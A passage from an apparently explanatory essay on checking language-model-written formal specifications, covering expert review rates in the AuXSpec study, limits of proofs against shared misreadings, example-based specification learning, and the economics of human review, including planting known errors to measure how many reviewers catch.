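The task was new to all the participants, and an engineer who works on one system for years would probably do better. The specifications were short, with 17 to 49 symbols each, whereas real policies can contain more than a thousand rules. The experiment did not cover knowledge graphs or proofs. A single link in a knowledge graph, such as "clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4", is probably much easier to judge, because the reader doesn't have to imagine every possible sequence of events.

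Experts can find some errors. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (*AuXSpec*, 2026) had language models write formal specifications in Lean for programming problems, then reviewed 300 of them by hand. All 300 had passed test cases and AI judges, yet the reviewers found errors in 21, or 7 per cent. Later attempts to prove the matching programs correct exposed one more. Because nobody had planted the errors, the study can't show what share the reviewers missed. A better test would put known errors into some specifications and count how many the reviewers found.

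### What machines can check, and what is left for people

A natural reply to these experiments is that programs should do most of the checking, since each check takes very little computation. A program could have compared the population figures in the answer about Brazil, and it can check all forty steps of a derivation every time, however reliable the system becomes.

This reply is right about any check that someone can specify exactly. For other checks, a language model can at least reduce the work. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) found that models were useful for flagging specifications that probably contained errors, but not reliable enough to make the final decision.

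A proof can miss an error of interpretation. In the AuXSpec project, each problem had two versions of its specification, one written to state the requirement and one that a computer could run on test cases. Attempts to prove that the versions agreed exposed errors in 31 of 3,037 problems, all of which had passed the tests and the AI judges. But in the 300 problems that experts reviewed, Wang and colleagues report nine errors where both versions contained the same misunderstanding, so a proof that they agreed could not reveal it. Dai and colleagues explain that checking for such misunderstandings cannot be fully automated, because only the user knows what she meant and no program can compare a formula with her intention unless she supplies more information.

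*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a system that spares users from reading formulas by showing them examples of behaviour and asking whether each is acceptable. Each answer rules out the candidate formulas that conflict with it. If each answer eliminated half of the candidates, 20 answers would be enough to pick one out of a million. For the capture-the-flag rules, the system could show a robot that waits at home and then stays at the flag. Someone who had approved the formulas would probably reject that plan at once. The method can still fail if none of the candidates is right or if the user misjudges an example.

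People also have to check the facts that go into a rule, such as whether the customer's kettle is faulty, and decide what a policy should require in cases it doesn't cover. A machine can suggest answers, but the shop or agency is responsible for the choice.

Human checking is most worthwhile on the parts of a system that many answers share. An expert would need 49 hours to read the rules that Amazon's service extracted from one long document. At $100 an hour, that would cost $4,900, or about 5 cents an answer over 100,000 answers. If the system is wrong 0.5 per cent of the time, each error costs $100, and faulty rules cause a fifth of the errors, then removing all the errors caused by faulty rules would be worth 10 cents an answer. The reading would therefore pay for itself, even though checking each answer might not. Because people did so badly at reading formal rules, the expert should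 probably spend much of that time judging examples that a solver generates from the rules.

An organisation can also measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. Suppose it plants 40 answers with known errors in a month's work, removes them before they reach any customer, and finds that the reviewers caught ten. It should then assume in its assurance case that reviewers catch about a quarter of such errors, with a plausible range of 13 to 41 per cent. Reviewers who know that some errors are planted, and that missing one counts against them, also have a reason to keep checking when real errors become rare.
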